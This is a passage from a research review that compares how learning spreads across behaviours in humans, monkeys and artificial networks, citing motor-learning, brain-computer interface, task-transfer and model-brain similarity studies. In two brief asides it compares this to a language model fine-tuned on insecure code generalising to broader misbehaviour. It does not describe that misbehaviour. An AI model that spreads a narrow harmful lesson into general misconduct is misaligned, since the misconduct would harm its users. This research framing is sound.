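When people learn to reach while a robotic handle pushes their hand off course, an error in one movement also changes their other movements. Thoroughman and Shadmehr (2000), in *Learning of action through adaptive combination of motor primitives*, explained this pattern with many neural elements whose outputs add up to a motor command. Each element responds most strongly to one hand velocity. An error adjusts the elements that were active, which changes every movement that uses them.

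This is the output-layer kernel again, with hand velocity in place of topic. If the elements cover all velocities evenly and their responses fall off as a Gaussian curve of width σ, the share of a correction that reaches a movement at distance d is

exp(−d²/4σ²).

That gives 78% at a distance of one width, 37% at two and 2% at four. The spread depends on how broadly the elements are tuned, and it occurs even under a local rule like the delta rule.

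Brain-computer interfaces show more directly what makes a lesson easy to learn. A monkey moves a cursor with the recorded activity of its motor cortex, and the researchers choose how that activity maps onto movement. Sadtler and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, first identified the patterns in which the neurons normally vary together, then changed the mapping. The monkeys learned more easily when the existing patterns were enough to control the cursor than when they had to produce new ones. Golub and colleagues (2018), in *Learning by neural reassociation*, found that the monkeys kept much the same set of patterns during this short-term learning and linked them to different movements.

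The brain seems to learn more easily when it can reuse an existing pattern. A language model that learns to produce insecure code by strengthening a feature it already has would be doing something similar. But learning speed is a rough measure of how easy a change is, because it depends both on the patterns the brain can produce and on the update rule that selects among them. The cursor experiments show which lessons are easy to learn, but not how far those lessons change other behaviour.

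### People and networks learning two tasks

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, measured how much an old lesson helps with a new one and how much the new one damages the old. They taught 305 people where six imaginary plants grow on a circular dial in summer and in winter. The same angle separated the two locations for every plant. For example, each plant's winter location might be 120° clockwise from its summer one.

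After 120 trials, participants spent another 120 on six new plants, without being told that the task had changed. The angle stayed the same for one group, shifted by 30° for another, and shifted by 180° for a third. Everyone then returned to the first six plants, with no further feedback about winter. The researchers paired each person with a small network that learned the same sequence by gradient descent.

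*Transfer* was the change in accuracy on winter locations when the new plants first appeared. *Interference* was the probability of applying the second angle to the first plants. Interference is a form of spillover, since training on the new plants changes the answers for the first plants, which weren't in that training.

| Comparison | People (95% interval) | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer: same angle minus 180° shift | 0.19 to 0.29 | 0.94 |
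| Transfer: 30° shift minus 180° shift | 0.13 to 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Interference: 30° shift minus 180° shift | 0.08 to 0.31 | Complete after the 30° shift, none after the 180° shift |

Similar tasks produced more transfer and more interference in both people and networks, which counts against the common view that people avoid interference altogether. But the differences in transfer were about four times as large in the networks, so people and networks matched much better in the ordering of the effects than in their size.

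When two tasks had similar angles, the networks used one subspace of their hidden activity for both, and learning the second task overwrote the first. After the 180° shift, the networks formed a separate subspace, learned more slowly at first and kept the old rule. This resembles Drake and Eberstadt's account of how full fine-tuning keeps insecure code separate from general misbehaviour.

A short calculation suggests that this transfer doesn't depend on gradient descent. Let W_s and W_w be the weights from the hidden layer to the summer and winter outputs. A network that has reduced the first task to its rule has, approximately,

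W_w = R W_s,

where R is a rotation by the learned angle. Feedback about a new plant's summer location changes that plant's hidden activity by some amount δ. The summer output moves by W_s δ, and the winter output moves by W_w δ = R W_s δ. Any update to the hidden activity that gets the summer location right therefore also applies the old angle to the winter location. A local learner that inherited these output weights would transfer the rule too, as the representation hypothesis predicts.

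Some people, whom Holton and colleagues call "lumpers", applied a single rule to all the plants. They transferred it well to new plants but had more interference when they returned to the old ones. "Splitters" avoided this interference and were better at remembering what was unique to each plant, but they transferred less and were worse at guessing the winter location of a plant for which they had never received winter feedback.

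The researchers reproduced both profiles with gradient descent by changing the scale of the networks' initial weights. Small weights led to rich training, in which the hidden activity came to reflect the shared rule. Large weights led to lazy training, in which each plant kept a more distinct code. So people who keep lessons apart and people who merge them could be using the same update rule. But this doesn't show that people use gradient descent, because other rules might produce the same profiles. It also isn't clear whether a lumper in this task would also be one in another.

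Two related studies suggest that the degree of overlap is what matters. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, both people and a network had trouble when two tasks relied on similar but not identical dimensions. When the dimensions were unrelated, sharing a structure across tasks made no difference to the network. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* starts from tasks that people can learn in sequence without forgetting, such as sorting fruit by size and then by colour. Its model learns which units to use in each context. This gating would make representations less similar between contexts, so it could keep a lesson narrow even if gradient descent trained the active units.

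### Do other update rules build brain-like representations?

A brain-like learner might also generalize differently because its update rule builds different representations. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) looked for such differences by comparing networks with brain scans. The networks had three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across an image, followed by two ordinary layers. They learned to classify 8,000 small photographs by backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding or spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), which changes a connection according to the order in which its two neurons fire. An untrained network served as a control.

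Leutenegger then showed the networks 720 photographs that three people had viewed in a scanner. For every pair of photographs, he calculated how different the network's two responses were and how different the brain's were, then computed the rank correlation between the two sets of differences. This method, called *representational similarity analysis*, is relevant to the kernel because both depend on which inputs a system represents as alike.

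The scores below cover the first visual area of the cortex (V1) and two higher areas, the object-responsive lateral occipital complex (LOC) and the inferior temporal cortex (IT). As a rough benchmark for the scans, the last row shows how well one person's differences matched the average of the other two people's.

| Network | Test accuracy | V1 | LOC | IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.0% | 0.053 | −0.003 | 0.004 |
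| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| STDP | 57.4% | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| One person against the others | – | 0.051 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

The untrained network appeared to match V1 best, and the four rules appeared about equally good in the higher areas, but both results provide little evidence about the rules.

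In the higher areas, the data are too noisy to show that predictive coding and backpropagation are equivalent. The 95% interval for their difference in LOC runs from −0.002 to 0.010, a range larger than either score. The networks also differ a lot in accuracy, so they had not learned the task equally well. In the predictive-coding and STDP networks, only the convolutional layers used a local rule, so the layer that Leutenegger compared with IT still learned by backpropagation.

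The predictive-coding rule may have barely changed the network's weights. In a correction to a companion paper, *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026), Leutenegger reports that the predictive-coding code changed the first layer's weights by only about 2% and never updated the third layer. If the main comparison used the same code, as its matching settings suggest, the layer compared with LOC still had its random starting weights.

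The same correction withdraws the companion paper's main finding, that local rules preserve V1-like structure better than backpropagation. A software bug had left two of the networks in training mode during the tests. After the fix, the V1 score fell over training by 0.040 under predictive coding and by 0.031 under backpropagation.

The untrained network's lead at V1 has not held up either. The networks had trained on images 32 pixels wide, but the comparison used 224-pixel images. Leutenegger varied the image size in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026). The untrained network's lead over backpropagation was 0.030 at 224 pixels and −0.001 at 32. A single number for each image's brightness matched V1 as well as the untrained network did.

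In a later reanalysis, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026), Leutenegger ran 28 versions of the V1 comparison on the same scans. The untrained network was clearly ahead in 5, clearly behind in 9, and indistinguishable from the backpropagation network in 14. In a second dataset of eight people, none of the 28 favoured the untrained network under the dataset's standard normalisation.

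He also used a more flexible method, which fits a weighted sum of the network's activity to each small volume of the scan. By that measure, the network trained with backpropagation predicted V1 better than the untrained network and those trained with the three other rules. But the fit was still poor, and a simple measure of brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than any of the networks.

Leutenegger traces the untrained network's apparent lead to a response pattern shared by all the images. If an analysis doesn't remove that pattern, two images can look alike because both produce strong responses, whatever they depict. Similarities measured in language models could mislead in the same way. For example, much of the similarity Tomihari found between unrelated texts could come from a component that almost every text shares.

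Backpropagation's small lead over the untrained network at LOC was more robust. It was positive in all 36 combinations of analysis choices that Leutenegger tried on the first dataset, although not always clearly above zero. So training probably makes the later layers somewhat more like the brain's. The scans don't show whether a local rule would build the same representations as backpropagation.

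### Looking for gradients in the brain

Networks trained by different rules can have similar activity, so matching a network's activity to the brain's may never be enough to identify the brain's learning rule. In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) looked for the learning signal itself. Their main model was DINOv3, a vision network that learns without labels by training one copy of itself to match another. For each image, they computed the model's activity in the forward pass and the gradients in the backward pass, then tested how well a linear map from each could predict brain responses.

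Functional MRI from eight people showed where brain responses occurred, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) from four people showed when. If the brain carries out something like backpropagation, the gradients should predict some of its activity. That activity should come later than the activity predicted by the forward pass, and it should run in the reverse order, from the deepest layers and highest brain areas down to the first.

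The gradients from DINOv3 and seven other vision models predicted brain responses. They also improved predictions that already used the models' forward activity, mostly in higher visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after the image appeared.

The order of the gradients did not fit backpropagation. In the forward pass, deeper layers best predicted areas further from V1, with a correlation of 0.35 between depth and distance. For gradients the correlation was −0.27, so gradients from deeper layers tended to match areas nearer V1. Forward activity from deeper layers also peaked later in the MEG recordings, as expected, but the gradients from all layers peaked at the same time as the last layer of the forward pass.

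This is the best evidence here against the idea that the brain closely follows backpropagation. It is also evidence against ordinary feedback alignment, which passes errors down one layer at a time. But the evidence is indirect. The gradients come from DINOv3's loss, and a brain could backpropagate errors from a different objective. The participants were not learning a task whose errors the researchers could track, and a brain might make most of its changes later, during replay. MRI and MEG also can't resolve the individual connections that learning changes.

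A gradient can also predict a brain response without being a learning signal. It depends on the image and the network's activity, so it may capture visual content that the forward measurements missed. Raugel and colleagues reduced this problem by testing what gradients add to forward activity, but they first had to compress both into a few hundred numbers.

Even if the brain doesn't backpropagate, it may share many of its representations with trained networks, which is how Raugel and colleagues interpret their results. A brain-like learner would then spread lessons differently mainly because of signal agreement, but it is uncertain whether it would spread them more or less widely. Direct feedback alignment, which sends the error to every layer at once, seems easier to reconcile with simultaneous peaks than a layer-by-layer backward pass. But in Bordelon and Pehlevan's very wide networks with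 fixed features, direct feedback alignment spread a correction further than gradient descent did.
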